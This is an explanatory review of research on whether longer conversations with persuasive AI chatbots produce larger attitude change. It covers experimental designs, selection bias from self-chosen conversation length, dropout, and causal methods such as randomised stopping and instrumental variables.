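# How the length of a conversation with a persuasive AI affects attitude change

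## What counts as more conversation, and how attitude change is measured

Conversational AI persuades someone when a written exchange with a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, changes what they believe or support. Experiments since 2024 have found that people's attitudes usually move in the direction the model argues, on subjects from conspiracy theories to tax policy. It is less clear how the size of the change depends on the amount of conversation. Ten minutes might change attitudes twice as much as five, or the first two or three replies might produce nearly all the change. The answer matters outside the laboratory, where few people may want to argue about politics with a chatbot for long. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, call this a critical bottleneck for real-world AI persuasion.

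### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with the same design. Participants, usually paid members of an online panel, rate an attitude on a numerical scale, exchange messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rate the same attitude again. A randomly assigned control group gives the same two ratings without a persuasive conversation in between.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind with 42,357 people in the UK, many of whom took part more than once. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a political issue, such as whether the country should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants answered three questions on scales of 0 to 100: how far they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea (with scores reversed), and whether it would have good consequences.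 The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular stance without revealing its goal. Most control participants chatted with a model about a harmless topic, such as cats, dogs or working from home.

The persuasive effect is the gap between the two groups at the end:

persuasive effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

Researchers score attitude change so that a positive number means movement in the direction the AI argued. On a scale of 0 to 100, they report the change in percentage points (pp). Suppose both groups start at 48, the persuaded group rises to 58 and the control group rises to 49. The effect is 9 pp rather than 10, because one point of the rise would have happened anyway.

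In practice most studies estimate the same quantity with a regression:

final rating = a + b × (1 if persuaded, 0 if control) + c × first rating + error

Here b is the persuasive effect. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the equation includes the first rating mainly to estimate b more precisely. That rating accounts for much of the variation between people that is unrelated to the conversation.

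In an influential early study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it. In the first experiment, belief fell by 21.4 percent in the treatment group and by 1.0 percent in the control group, which talked with the AI about a neutral topic. The persuasive effect was 16.8 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13.8 to 19.7. In a second experiment, the effect was 12.3 points.

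Costello and colleagues also express the first result, 16.8 points, as 1.15 standard deviations. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely ratings vary between people, and dividing by it lets researchers compare effects across different scales. But the converted figure also depends on how much the sample varies. These two figures imply an SD of about 15 points, which is small, and the study admitted only people whose belief was above the midpoint of the scale. In a sample with an SD of 30 points, the same 16.8 points would be 0.56 SD.

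The meaning of an effect also depends on the comparison group. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, compared Americans who talked to a model arguing for Kamala Harris with others who talked to one arguing for Donald Trump. That experiment had no neutral group, so the difference between the two groups combines the effects of both models and will usually be larger than the effect of either model measured against a control. In their separate experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, the control group talked to a model that argued for cats over dogs.

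*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) did not instruct its models to persuade. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed policy proposals, 65 in all, and the rest discussed travel. The study compared the resulting opinion shifts with those from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, debates in small groups and questions experts. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain it in the chats too.

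*DeliberationBench* measures how far participants moved on a scale of 0 to 10, regardless of direction. The average movement was 0.94 on questions of US politics and 1.30 on questions about AI chatbots. If one person goes up a point and another goes down a point, the average movement is one point but the persuasive effect is zero, so an average of 0.94 does not correspond to a persuasive effect of 9.4 percentage points.

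### Units of dose

Researchers who study conversation length borrow the word "dose" from medicine for the amount of persuasive conversation a person receives. They can measure it in minutes or in turns, where a turn (or "round" in some papers) is one message from the person and the AI's reply. The AI's word count roughly measures how much argument the person had to read, while the person's own word count is a better indicator of how much effort they put in. Researchers can also count the fact-checkable claims the AI makes, a number that Hackenburg and colleagues call information density. Sessions are the natural unit when people return to the same chatbot on different days.

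Two chats can match on one measure of length and differ on all the others. For example, Anna and Ben might each take four turns discussing net zero with an AI. Anna writes 40 words and reads 240, containing four claims, in four minutes. Ben writes 320 words and reads 800, containing 24 claims, in 15 minutes spread over two evenings. A study that records only turns would count these as equal amounts of conversation.

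Conversations with more messages do not always contain more claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. In the experiment that included this version, the AI sent between 6 and 7 messages per conversation under the facts instruction and about 8 under "deep canvassing", an instruction to draw out the person's views before arguing. Which of these two kinds of conversation counts as the larger dose therefore depends on whether dose is measured in messages or claims. Whether the messages or the claims change attitudes is a separate question.

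### How long the studied conversations are

Researchers either fix the number of turns or set limits and let participants stop when they like. Costello and colleagues fixed it at three, as a compromise between a substantive exchange and a study that people would finish. Lin and colleagues' US experiment also used three turns, and participants talked for roughly six minutes, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The four experiments in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* used three to five turns. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics, ended each conversation after three messages from each side. Hackenburg and colleagues and Hewitt and colleagues let participants choose between two and ten turns.

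| Study | Permitted length | Average length | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | 3 rounds, fixed | 8.4 minutes | Rounds after the person's opening statement of reasons |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 2 to 10 turns | 7 turns, 9 minutes | Apparently the AI's messages |
| Lin and colleagues | 3 rounds (US); 3 to 5 across four experiments | About 6 minutes (US) | Rounds after written answers about the person's priorities |
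| *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* | 3 rounds, fixed | 3 rounds | One message from each side per round |
| Hewitt and colleagues | 2 to 10 messages from the person | 6.6 messages, 10 minutes | The person's messages only |

Hackenburg and colleagues report "7 turns" per conversation. Their supplement lists the messages sent in every condition, and pooling the persuasive dialogues gives about 7.3 from the AI and 6.1 from the person. The AI sent more because it was instructed to open with a greeting and then start persuading. If a turn means a message and its reply, the average conversation had about six turns, plus the AI's opening message. That is close to the 6.6 messages in *DeliberationBench*, even though the models there were not trying to persuade anyone. Both studies set a minimum of two and a maximum of ten, which probably explains some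 of the similarity.

Two studies can have conversations of similar length in minutes but very different numbers of turns. Participants in the conspiracy study took nearly as long over three rounds as those of Hackenburg and colleagues took over roughly twice as many, at 2.8 minutes per round against about 1.5. Length also varied considerably among participants who could choose how long to talk. In the first set of chats that Hackenburg and colleagues collected, participants sent an average of 6.9 messages (SD 2.5), with lengths spread over most of the permitted range. The conversations in all of these experiments were far shorter than an hour.

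### Possible shapes of the curve

A dose-response curve gives the average attitude change that each dose would cause if researchers assigned people to it. Write E(d) for the persuasive effect after d turns. The simplest possibility is a straight line, in which every turn adds the same amount s:

E(d) = s × d

A line cannot go on forever, since the scale ends at 100, but it could hold over the first ten turns. The main rival is an early rise followed by a plateau, a stretch where further conversation adds little or nothing:

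E(d) = E_max × (1 − exp(−kd))

E_max is the ceiling that the effect approaches, and k sets how quickly it gets there. The marginal gain, meaning what turn number d adds to the turns before it, is

E(d) − E(d − 1) = E_max × (1 − exp(−k)) × exp(−k(d − 1))

so each turn adds a constant fraction, exp(−k), of what the previous turn added. Take a ceiling of 10 pp and k = 0.5. The first turn adds 3.9 pp, the second 2.4, the third 1.4, the fourth 0.9 and the fifth 0.5. More than three quarters of the possible change has happened by the end of the third turn.

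Now compare a straight line that reaches the same effect at seven turns. These are invented numbers, chosen to show the arithmetic:

| Turns | Straight line, effect in pp | Early rise then plateau, effect in pp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 7 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 13.9 | 9.9 |

Extending a conversation from seven turns to ten would add more than 4 percentage points to the effect if it grows linearly with the number of turns, but about 0.2 points if it levels off. Cutting the conversation to three turns would lose more than half the effect if growth is linear and a fifth if it levels off.

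The effect could also have a threshold, staying small until some point in the conversation and then climbing. Deep canvassing might behave this way, because its instructions tell the model to hold back evidence and argument until it understands the person's view, so the early turns contain little persuasion by design. Another plausible shape is a rise followed by a fall, if people tire of the conversation or grow irritated, or if the model runs out of good arguments and turns to weak ones.

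All of these curves show averages, which can change smoothly even when no individual does. Suppose that at every turn, each person who has not yet moved has a 39 percent chance of jumping 10 points and staying there. The group average would then follow the plateau curve in the table almost exactly. It would flatten because few people were left to move, and the turn at which they jumped would differ from person to person.

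An experiment with one fixed length measures only one point on the curve, in addition to the control group's effect, which is zero by definition. Any of the four shapes can pass through those two points. A persuasive effect of 9.7 pp after seven turns would fit both columns of the table equally well, and a larger sample would only make that estimate more precise.

The average effect is even less informative when participants choose how long to talk, because it combines the effects of conversations of different lengths. If half the participants took two turns and half took ten, the average length would be six turns. The plateau curve above would give an average effect of 8.1 pp, although its value at six turns is 9.5 pp.

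Results from different studies can't fill in the missing points either. Costello and colleagues found an effect of 16.8 points after three rounds, while Hackenburg and colleagues found an average of 9.4 pp after conversations about twice as long. This difference doesn't show that longer conversations persuade less, because everyone in the conspiracy study began on the opposite side from the AI, whereas many participants in the political experiments already agreed with it and had less room to move. Among those who initially disagreed, Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 15.2 pp, which is between the results of the two conspiracy experiments. The studies also differed in topic, model and country.

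A single study that lets participants choose how long to talk includes conversations of every length from two turns to ten, all on the same kind of task. Sorting participants by length would produce what looks like a curve relating length to attitude change, but their reasons for stopping when they did may also affect how far they can be persuaded.

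## Why people who talk longer cannot simply be compared with people who stop early

Hackenburg and colleagues paid a fixed fee to everyone who completed two turns, so any further turns were voluntary. Even before the conversation began, people who went on to turn eight may therefore have differed from those who stopped at turn two.

### One person, many possible attitudes

Statisticians use potential outcomes to describe this problem. Y(d) is the attitude a person would report after a conversation of d turns, and Y(0) is the attitude they would report without one. Carla, for example, might report 50 with no conversation, 56 after two turns, 58 after five and 58 after eight. But she has only one conversation. If she stops after five turns, the researcher sees Y(5) = 58 and never learns the other three numbers, so nobody can observe that three more turns would not have changed her attitude.

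Researchers compare group averages, which works when the groups are alike. Randomly assigning participants to different kinds of chat makes those groups alike, but if participants choose when to stop, it doesn't ensure that those who talk longer are like those who stop early.

Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary experiment that assigns people to a rude or a polite chatbot. Given the rude one, a therapist calms the exchange down, while an internet troll trades insults. Their conversations differ because of traits that probably also affect how they answer the questions afterwards. Comparing the two assigned groups still gives the effect of being assigned to a rude chatbot rather than a polite one, but comparing people by the conversations they actually had mixes the effect of the conversation with differences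 between the people. Comparing people by conversation length has the same problem, because length depends on the person as well as the chatbot.

The mixture can be written out. Let D be the number of turns a person actually takes. The gap between people who took eight turns and people who took two is

Mean[Y(8) | D = 8] − Mean[Y(2) | D = 2]
= Mean[Y(8) − Y(2) | D = 8] + (Mean[Y(2) | D = 8] − Mean[Y(2) | D = 2])

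The first term on the second line is the effect of six further turns on the people who took them. The term in brackets is selection bias, the difference there would have been between the two groups even if everyone had stopped after two turns. Self-selection makes this term differ from zero, because people choose how long to talk for reasons related to how persuadable they are. Subtracting each person's first rating does not remove the bias, because two people who start with the same rating may still differ in how easily they are persuaded.

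### An invented example and its reverse

In a hypothetical group, everyone starts with an attitude score of 50 and would stay there without a conversation. Half are curious, and they move 10 points and stay for eight turns. The other half are wary, and they move 2 points and stop after two turns. Each person would have moved just as far in any conversation of at least two turns.

When these people are sorted by conversation length, those who talked for eight turns show a change of 10 points and those who stopped after two show a change of 2. The six extra turns had no effect, although the comparison makes them appear to add 8 points, or 1.3 points per turn. The dose-response curve is flat from the second turn on, at 6 points, the average of 10 and 2. A campaign that trusted the comparison and kept everyone talking for eight turns would still get an average change of 6 points.

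Now suppose that people stop once they agree. Quick people gain 4 percentage points per turn and agree after two turns, and further turns would have added nothing. Slow people gain 1 point per turn and need eight turns to move the same 8 points. Short and long chats would then show the same attitude change, even though slow people made three quarters of their change after the second turn. If the two groups were the same size and researchers set everyone's length, the average change would be 5 points after two turns and 8 points after eight.

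| Invented group | Turns chosen | Change after 2 turns | Change after 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious (first example) | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Wary (first example) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Quick (second example) | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Slow (second example) | 8 | 2 | 8 |

The researcher sees each group's attitude change only at the number of turns that group chose. The resulting bias can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect of length. If slow people gained half a point per turn, they would finish 4 points up after eight turns, and long chats would seem to persuade less than short ones even though every extra turn helped.

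Psychotherapy researchers have argued about this second pattern for decades, as Payne, Stringer and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reviewing methodological approaches to dose-response modelling in complex interventions*. In 1986 Howard and colleagues treated a therapy session as a unit of dose and fitted a curve in which each session helped less than the one before. Ten years later Barkham and colleagues compared 8 sessions with 16 in a trial and found that patients who attended fewer sessions improved faster. On their account, the length of therapy depends partly on how well the patient is doing. A curve that pools all patients could then flatten just because those who improve fastest have already left therapy. According to Payne and colleagues, the evidence still does not settle which account is right.

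### Other reasons for stopping

Interest in the topic could bias the comparison in either direction. Someone who follows politics may enjoy the argument and stay for all ten turns, but hold a firm view that hardly changes. Someone with no interest may be easy to persuade but leave early. Researchers therefore can't assume that self-selection always exaggerates the effect of length.

Some problems with the comparison arise only when length is measured in particular units. A wordy person adds words and minutes but no turns, and also gives the AI more to respond to. A slow typist adds minutes without adding any argument. The amount of argument per minute also depends on how fast the persuader writes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that elite competitive debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words,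 while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly, so ten minutes with a debater contains far less argument than ten minutes with the AI.

What happens during a conversation also affects how long it lasts. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a message expressing romantic interest, from either the person or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. Those chats were not persuasion experiments, and the correlation does not show that the message caused the person to stay. But a good argument at turn three could plausibly change someone's attitude and also affect whether they continue. Length would then be partly a result of persuasion, and no questionnaire given before the chat could capture the reason for stopping.

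### People who leave before the final question

When people quit before the final question, researchers have no second rating for them, which can create a false length effect even if length is assigned at random. Suppose 80 of every 100 people move 10 points regardless of length, while the other 20 never move and find long chats tiresome. If everyone is assigned a short chat, all 100 finish and the average change is 8 points. If everyone is assigned a long chat, the 20 who never move quit, and the average among those who remain is 10 points. The longer chat appears to add 2 points only because the people it didn't persuade are missing from the average.

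Referee 3 raised this concern about Lin and colleagues' election experiments in the published peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. The referee asked what effect dropout had and whether the authors could check when people left, because "those willing to continue may also be more amenable to LLMs."

The authors replied that they could not tell when people had left, because their platform saved a conversation only if the participant completed it. Of the 2,457 people in the US election experiment who answered all the pre-chat questions, 2,306 finished the study, a loss of 6 percent. Dropout did not differ significantly between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump conditions, or between chats about policy and chats about the candidates' personal characteristics. Those who finished in each condition were also similar on more than 20 characteristics measured beforehand.

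This reply supports the comparison between the two candidates' chatbots. It does not show whether the people who stayed were easier to persuade than those who left, since both conditions could have lost the same number of resistant people. With so few missing, the distortion is probably small. If the missing people would have ended up 10 points away from the rest, including them would change a condition's average by about 0.6 points. An experiment comparing three turns with ten could lose many more people, and unevenly across conditions.

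Referee 3 also asked whether everyone had made full use of the three rounds, and whether the conversations got longer or shorter as they went on. The authors counted the words in participants' messages. First messages averaged about 32 words in the US, 24 in Canada and 15 in Poland. Messages became 1.4 words shorter with each further round in the US and 0.9 words shorter in Canada, but did not change significantly in Poland. American participants were still writing about 29 words in the third round. Effort barely declined among people who finished, but the counts leave out everyone who quit, because the platform kept none of their messages.

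Another referee noted that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than voters in general. Assigning the length of the chat doesn't remove this difference, so even a perfect experiment can measure how attitude change varies with length only for the kind of people who take part.

### Adjusting for traits measured beforehand

The simplest remedy is to compare people who talked longer with people who stopped early but gave similar answers before the chat about, for instance, their age, education, political interest and trust in AI. Researchers can combine many such traits into a propensity score, the estimated probability that a person with those traits has a conversation of a given length. A study with data only from voluntary chats has little choice but to use some version of this method.

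Comparing people with the same measured traits rests on two assumptions. The first is that whatever else makes them stop is unrelated to how far they can be persuaded, which the data cannot confirm. The second, called overlap, is that people with the same traits sometimes talk for a long time and sometimes stop early. In the first invented example, a questionnaire that perfectly separated the curious from the wary would remove the bias but leave nothing to compare, because no curious person stopped after two turns.

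The traits researchers control for must also be measured before the chat. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) compared several AI interventions with different numbers of rounds, then repeated the analysis controlling for each participant's total chat time. The main findings held. But chat time depends partly on the intervention, so controlling for it can introduce bias. Someone who spends eight minutes in a two-round condition is probably a slow or careful writer, while someone who finishes a five-round condition in eight minutes is probably fast. Matching them on chat time pairs people who differ in other ways, which undoes some of the balance that random assignment created between conditions.

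### Assigning the length

If researchers assign people to different numbers of turns, and everyone complies and answers the final question, the group averages show the dose-response curve directly. Quartagno, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *The DURATIONS randomised trial design*, propose a design like this for medical treatment. It randomises patients to several durations, such as 8, 10, 12 and so on up to 20 days of antibiotics, and fits a flexible curve through the cure rates. In simulations with 500 patients spread over five to seven durations, the average error of the curve was within 5 percent in 95 percent of cases. They also suggest defining the point where a curve levels off as the duration after which its slope stays below a threshold, such as 2 percent.

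Persuasion experiments might need many more people, because the differences of interest are small. On the earlier illustrative plateau curve, the fourth turn adds about 0.9 percentage points. If final ratings have an SD of 18 points after adjusting for the first rating, an experiment would need more than 6,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between three turns and four. Comparing three turns with ten, or fitting one curve through all the groups, takes fewer people, but fitting a curve requires an assumption about its shape.

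Many studies give every conversation the same length. Participants then can't choose when to stop, but these studies measure attitude change at only one length. *Talk2AI* (2026), for example, followed people over repeated conversations with AI, and every session lasted ten turns.

An assigned turn may also differ from a voluntary one. Someone who wanted to leave after two turns may just type "ok" for the next six. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), in which most dialogues had exactly four turns, excluded cases where a participant's messages averaged under 10 characters or their replies averaged under 5 seconds. Such filters remove careless data, but they also select people by how they behaved during the chat. If long assigned chats produce more one-word answers, the filter removes more people from the long group, which has the same consequences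 as dropout.

Alternatively, researchers can assign a maximum length and let people stop before it. Comparing everyone who had a maximum of eight turns with everyone who had a maximum of two gives an intent-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being assigned to a condition whether or not people make use of it. In the first invented example, both groups average 6 pp, so the estimated effect is correctly zero. In the second, the groups average 8 pp and 5 pp, so the higher maximum adds 3 pp. This comparison is valid only if the maximum changes nothing except when the chat ends. If the model is told it has only two turns, it may put its best arguments first, and the experiment would then compare two ways of arguing as well as two lengths.

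### Stopping at a random turn

Keeping the stopping turn secret solves that last problem. Before each chat, the software draws this turn at random and tells neither the person nor the model. When the conversation reaches it, the chat ends and the final attitude question appears. Until then, people with different stopping turns have the same kind of conversation. Each person rates their attitude only once after the chat begins, so repeated questions can't influence the answer. People who leave before their stopping turn still get the final question, and the analysis keeps them in their assigned group.

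The software can also wait until, say, turn four and then randomly end half of the conversations still running. Cancer researchers use a similar design, the randomised discontinuation trial, in which everyone starts on treatment and only patients who meet some condition at the end of the first stage are randomised. *Estimands for Randomized Discontinuation Designs in Oncology* (2025) explains that what happens before randomisation affects which patients are studied, but does not distort the estimated effect for those patients. For chats, the design estimates the effect of going past turn four for people who are still talking by then, but not for those who left at turn two. Fresh and Shin propose a more general version, in which researchers randomise the AI's next message at a chosen point. The result again applies only to conversations that get that far.

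Both versions assume that the interruption itself has no effect. A person cut off mid-argument may be annoyed, or may miss the chance to raise an objection. If annoyed people skip the final question, dropout becomes a problem again.

### Random encouragement and the Wald ratio

Researchers who do not want to interrupt anyone can encourage a random half of participants to continue, perhaps with a message such as "Is there anything else you'd like to discuss?" Some will ignore it. The encouragement serves as an instrument, a source of random variation in a dose that people otherwise choose for themselves. Let Z be 1 for people who receive the encouragement and 0 for the rest. The Wald ratio divides the effect of encouragement on attitudes by its effect on the number of turns:

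Wald ratio = (Mean[Y | Z = 1] − Mean[Y | Z = 0]) / (Mean[D | Z = 1] − Mean[D | Z = 0])

If encouraged people average 7 turns and a 9-point change, and the others average 5 turns and an 8-point change, dividing the 1-point difference by the 2-turn difference gives half a point per extra turn. An assigned maximum can serve as an instrument in the same way. In the second invented example, raising the maximum from two to eight turns increases the average length from 2 to 5 turns and the average change from 5 to 8 points. Dividing the 3-point increase by the 3-turn increase gives 1 point per turn, which is what the slow people gain.

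In the 1990s, the economists Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens worked out the conditions under which such a ratio has a causal meaning, which Girard and Guyonvarch (2024) review in *Bridging Methodologies*. Encouragement must be random and must change the dose. It must affect attitudes only through the dose (exclusion), and it must not raise some people's doses while lowering others' (monotonicity).

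In the simplest case, the dose is yes or no, such as whether someone has a persuasive conversation at all. The ratio then gives the complier average causal effect, which is the effect on people who received the treatment because they were assigned to it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) estimate this effect in a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

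The exclusion condition is hard to satisfy with conversations, because most things that make a chat longer also change it in other ways. In one part of the 2026 study with human debaters, the AI was 4.1 pp more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching, and its chats averaged 6.5 turns, compared with 4.7 for theirs. Treating the choice of persuader as an instrument for length would give 2.3 pp per extra turn. But the experiment also included a version of the AI that wrote short messages at human speed. Its chats averaged 6.4 turns, yet it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, so the same calculation gives zero. The two versions of the AI differed by 4.2 pp and a tenth of a turn, which would imply an absurd 42 pp per turn. Hackenburg and colleagues use the turn counts to show that longer conversations cannot explain why the normal AI did better than the slowed one;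 they do not calculate these ratios.

Monotonicity can fail if encouragement annoys some people into leaving early. Suppose encouragement leads 60 percent of participants to take two more turns, worth 1 point each to them, and 20 percent to stop two turns sooner, when each turn would have been worth 3 points to them. Averaged over all participants, the gain and the loss are both 1.2 points, so the Wald ratio is zero even though every turn persuades the person who takes it. Researchers can partly check for this by comparing the share of people who reach each turn. If monotonicity holds and encouragement lengthens chats, that share must be at least as high with encouragement as without it at every turn. Passing this check does not prove monotonicity, because people who stay longer can offset a smaller number who leave early.

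### Why the ratio does not give the curve

Even when every condition holds, a dose with many levels complicates the result. Let D₁ be the number of turns a person would take with encouragement and D₀ the number without it. Angrist and Imbens showed that

Wald ratio = Σⱼ wⱼ × Mean[Y(j) − Y(j − 1) | D₁ ≥ j > D₀]

with weights

wⱼ = P(D₁ ≥ j > D₀) / Σₖ P(D₁ ≥ k > D₀)

Each term is the marginal gain from turn j among people who reach that turn only because of the encouragement. Turns with more such people receive more weight. Someone who goes from four turns to six because of the encouragement counts towards both turn five and turn six.

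On the illustrative plateau curve, encouragement that moves people from two turns to four gives a ratio of about 1.2 pp per turn, the average gain from turns three and four. Encouragement that moves people from six turns to eight gives less than 0.2 pp per turn. Both ratios are correct for the turns they cover. A researcher who had only the first might conclude that ten turns would produce 12 pp, but the curve never rises above 10 pp. The researcher also couldn't tell a plateau from a straight line, because a line with a slope of 1.2 pp per turn would give the same ratio.

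Dividing chats into "long" and "short" distorts the estimate further. Suppose encouragement adds one turn to everyone's chat, each turn shifts attitudes by 1 point, and a fifth of participants cross the line from short to long. Dividing the 1-point average shift by 0.2 makes a long chat appear to shift attitudes by 5 points. This is wrong because the 1 point reflects everyone's extra turn, while the 0.2 counts only the people who crossed the line. Girard and Guyonvarch note that this kind of coding overstates the effect but gets its direction right.

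Using several instruments, such as encouraging some people at turn three and others at turn seven, can reveal more of the curve. Researchers usually combine instruments with two-stage least squares, a regression that first predicts each person's dose from the instruments and then relates attitudes to the predicted dose. *Identifying Causal Effects of Discrete, Ordered and Continuous Treatments using Multiple Instrumental Variables* (2023) describes the resulting estimate as a weighted average of weighted averages, in which some weights can be negative if monotonicity holds only in a weaker form. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) shows that two valid analyses can estimate different quantities, so different results do not mean that either instrument is faulty. Researchers also have to choose the curve's general form before estimating it.

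Encouragement must also strongly affect how long people talk. Ginestet, Emsley and Landau (2017), in *Dose–response modeling in mental health using stein‐like estimators with instrumental variables*, explain that instruments reduce bias but make estimates less precise, and that very weak ones can leave as much bias as an ordinary regression. In *Effectiveness of a community-based rehabilitation programme following hip fracture*, a trial that offered one group extra rehabilitation sessions, even random assignment to that group was a weak instrument for the number of sessions people received. A polite request to keep chatting could easily be a weak instrument for conversation length too.

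### Predicting each person's length from earlier behaviour

Before the experiment begins, researchers can also estimate how long each person is likely to talk, for example from an earlier chat on a neutral topic. They then divide both the persuasion group and the control group into likely long talkers and likely short talkers, and calculate the persuasive effect separately for each type. Velez and colleagues did something similar by rerunning participants' earlier conversations with the persuasive instructions. Because the prediction uses only information from before random assignment, the comparison with the control group is fair for both types.

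The difference between the two effects is harder to interpret, because the control group removes differences in where the two groups would have ended up without a chat, but not differences in how easily a chat persuades them. In the first invented example, perfect predictions would give an effect of 10 pp for long talkers and 2 pp for short talkers, the same 8 pp gap as the simple comparison.

Ginestet and colleagues estimate how the benefit of therapy differs between patients who would attend different numbers of sessions. They use data from a schizophrenia trial that offered psychological therapy to 104 patients and usual care to 103. They define a patient's dose as the number of sessions that patient would attend if offered therapy, which nobody can observe in the usual-care group. The estimate could help a clinic judge who benefits most, but it shows how much an extra session helps only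 if patients who would attend many sessions and patients who would attend few respond equally well to the same number.

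## Studies that compare longer and shorter voluntary chats

Researchers began studying how chat time relates to attitude change before chatbots built on large language models were common. The earlier chatbots offered a fixed set of answers, and users chose how many to read and how long to spend on them.

### Vaccine chatbots with prewritten answers

Altay, Hacquin and colleagues (2021) tested a chatbot of this kind on 701 people in France in *Information delivered by a chatbot has a positive impact on COVID-19 vaccines*. The chatbot covered 51 common questions (Healthcare in Europe, *Addressing coronavirus vaccine hesitancy*). Vaccine specialists had approved its answers, according to ENS, the Paris institution where several of the researchers worked. After a few minutes with the chatbot, the number of users with a positive view of the vaccines rose from 145 to 199 out of 338, or from 43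 to 59 percent (Gavi, *Are chatbots better than humans at fighting vaccine hesitancy?*).

Brand and Stafford (2022) point out in *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines* that the chatbot had a stronger effect on people who spent the most time with it. The extra reading may have persuaded these people further, but they may also have differed from the others at the start. Brand and Stafford also describe a related study by Altay and others, in which a similar chatbot answered objections to genetically modified food. For three of its four arguments, the best predictor of whether someone opened the argument was how negative their view on that point had been beforehand. In a chatbot like this, people with more objections would open more answers and stay longer. They would also have more room to become favourable, so people who stayed longer could show larger gains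 even if the later answers added nothing. If people with many objections were also the hardest to persuade, the bias would instead make longer chats look less effective.

The food study included a condition that displayed all the arguments at once. People spent longer on that page than others spent with the chatbot, and the chatbot changed attitudes no more than the page did. Time spent statistically mediated the format's effect on attitudes, meaning that the format appeared to change attitudes by changing how long people stayed. Random assignment shows that the format affected how long people stayed, but not that the extra time changed their attitudes.

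Brand and Stafford wanted to know why the French vaccine chatbot had worked. They recruited 716 UK adults, including 479 who had said they were against COVID-19 vaccines and 237 who had said they were neutral. Everyone read four question-and-answer dialogues of 200 to 500 words each, adapted from the French chatbot. Half chose their dialogues and the other half saw a random selection. Before and after reading, participants rated five statements, such as that the vaccines are safe, from 1 to 7. Attitudes improved by about the same amount in both groups, and the share who said they would refuse a vaccine fell from 53 to 44 percent.

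The median viewing time was 4 minutes. People above the median, who took between 4 and 16 minutes, improved their attitudes more than people below it. The difference was 0.478 (89 percent interval 0.342 to 0.605) on the statistical model's scale, which does not correspond to points on the rating scale. The average improvement across all participants was about 2.0 on the model's scale. If the two halves were equal in size, the slower half improved by roughly 2.2 and the faster half by roughly 1.8, so the faster half made about four fifths of the slower half's gain in less than 4 minutes.

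Brand and Stafford found no clear difference between the two halves in intentions to get vaccinated. The estimate was 0.207, with an interval from −0.146 to 0.570, so the result is compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage for slow readers to a substantial advantage.

The researchers had not planned to analyze time. Their preregistration, the plan they published before collecting data, was to compare choosing dialogues with seeing random ones. When they found no difference, they checked whether choice had mattered for people who spent longer on the dialogues. It hadn't, but they found an association between time spent and attitudes, which they label exploratory.

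Their model allows for some people giving higher ratings than others in general, but it doesn't adjust for education, trust in science or interest in the subject. Self-selection probably exaggerates the benefit of time here, since someone hostile to vaccines may click through the text without reading it. Some people seem to have done this. Four dialogues contain 800 to 2,000 words, and reading 1,400 words in 4 minutes means reading 350 words a minute, which is faster than most adults read. Part of the difference may therefore be between people who read the dialogues and people who skimmed them.

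Everyone also had roughly the same amount of text to read, so viewing time measures attention better than amount of argument. The comparison cannot show whether a careful reader would have gained anything from a fifth dialogue. Brand and Stafford nevertheless conclude that encouraging people to "spend quality time with the information" is key to improving attitudes. An unplanned comparison of fast and slow readers is weak support for that causal claim.

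*Efficacy, Usability, and Acceptability of a Chatbot for Promoting COVID-19 Vaccination*, a pilot study of another vaccine chatbot, covers much longer use. Its 46 users, young adults who were unvaccinated or hesitant about boosters, spent an average of 64 minutes with the chatbot over a week (SD 47). Hesitancy tended to fall more among those who used it for longer (rank correlation 0.26, p = .08). With so few people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.5, so there could be no relationship or a fairly strong one. The correlation is also not adjusted for who chose to use the chatbot most. People who were already wavering may have had the most questions, which would push the correlation upwards.

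### Turn counts in the Hackenburg experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments include more than 91,000 persuasive conversations with language models, and participants could leave after two turns, so the data seem well suited to studying voluntary length. The researchers don't report how attitude change varied with the number of turns a person took, and no section of their supplement is devoted to the question. They keep the conversation logs private to protect participants.

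They write that "lengthy, information-dense conversations are most effective at shifting political attitudes." Their direct evidence on format is that conversations persuaded more than a static 200-word message, which does not show that long conversations persuade more than short ones.

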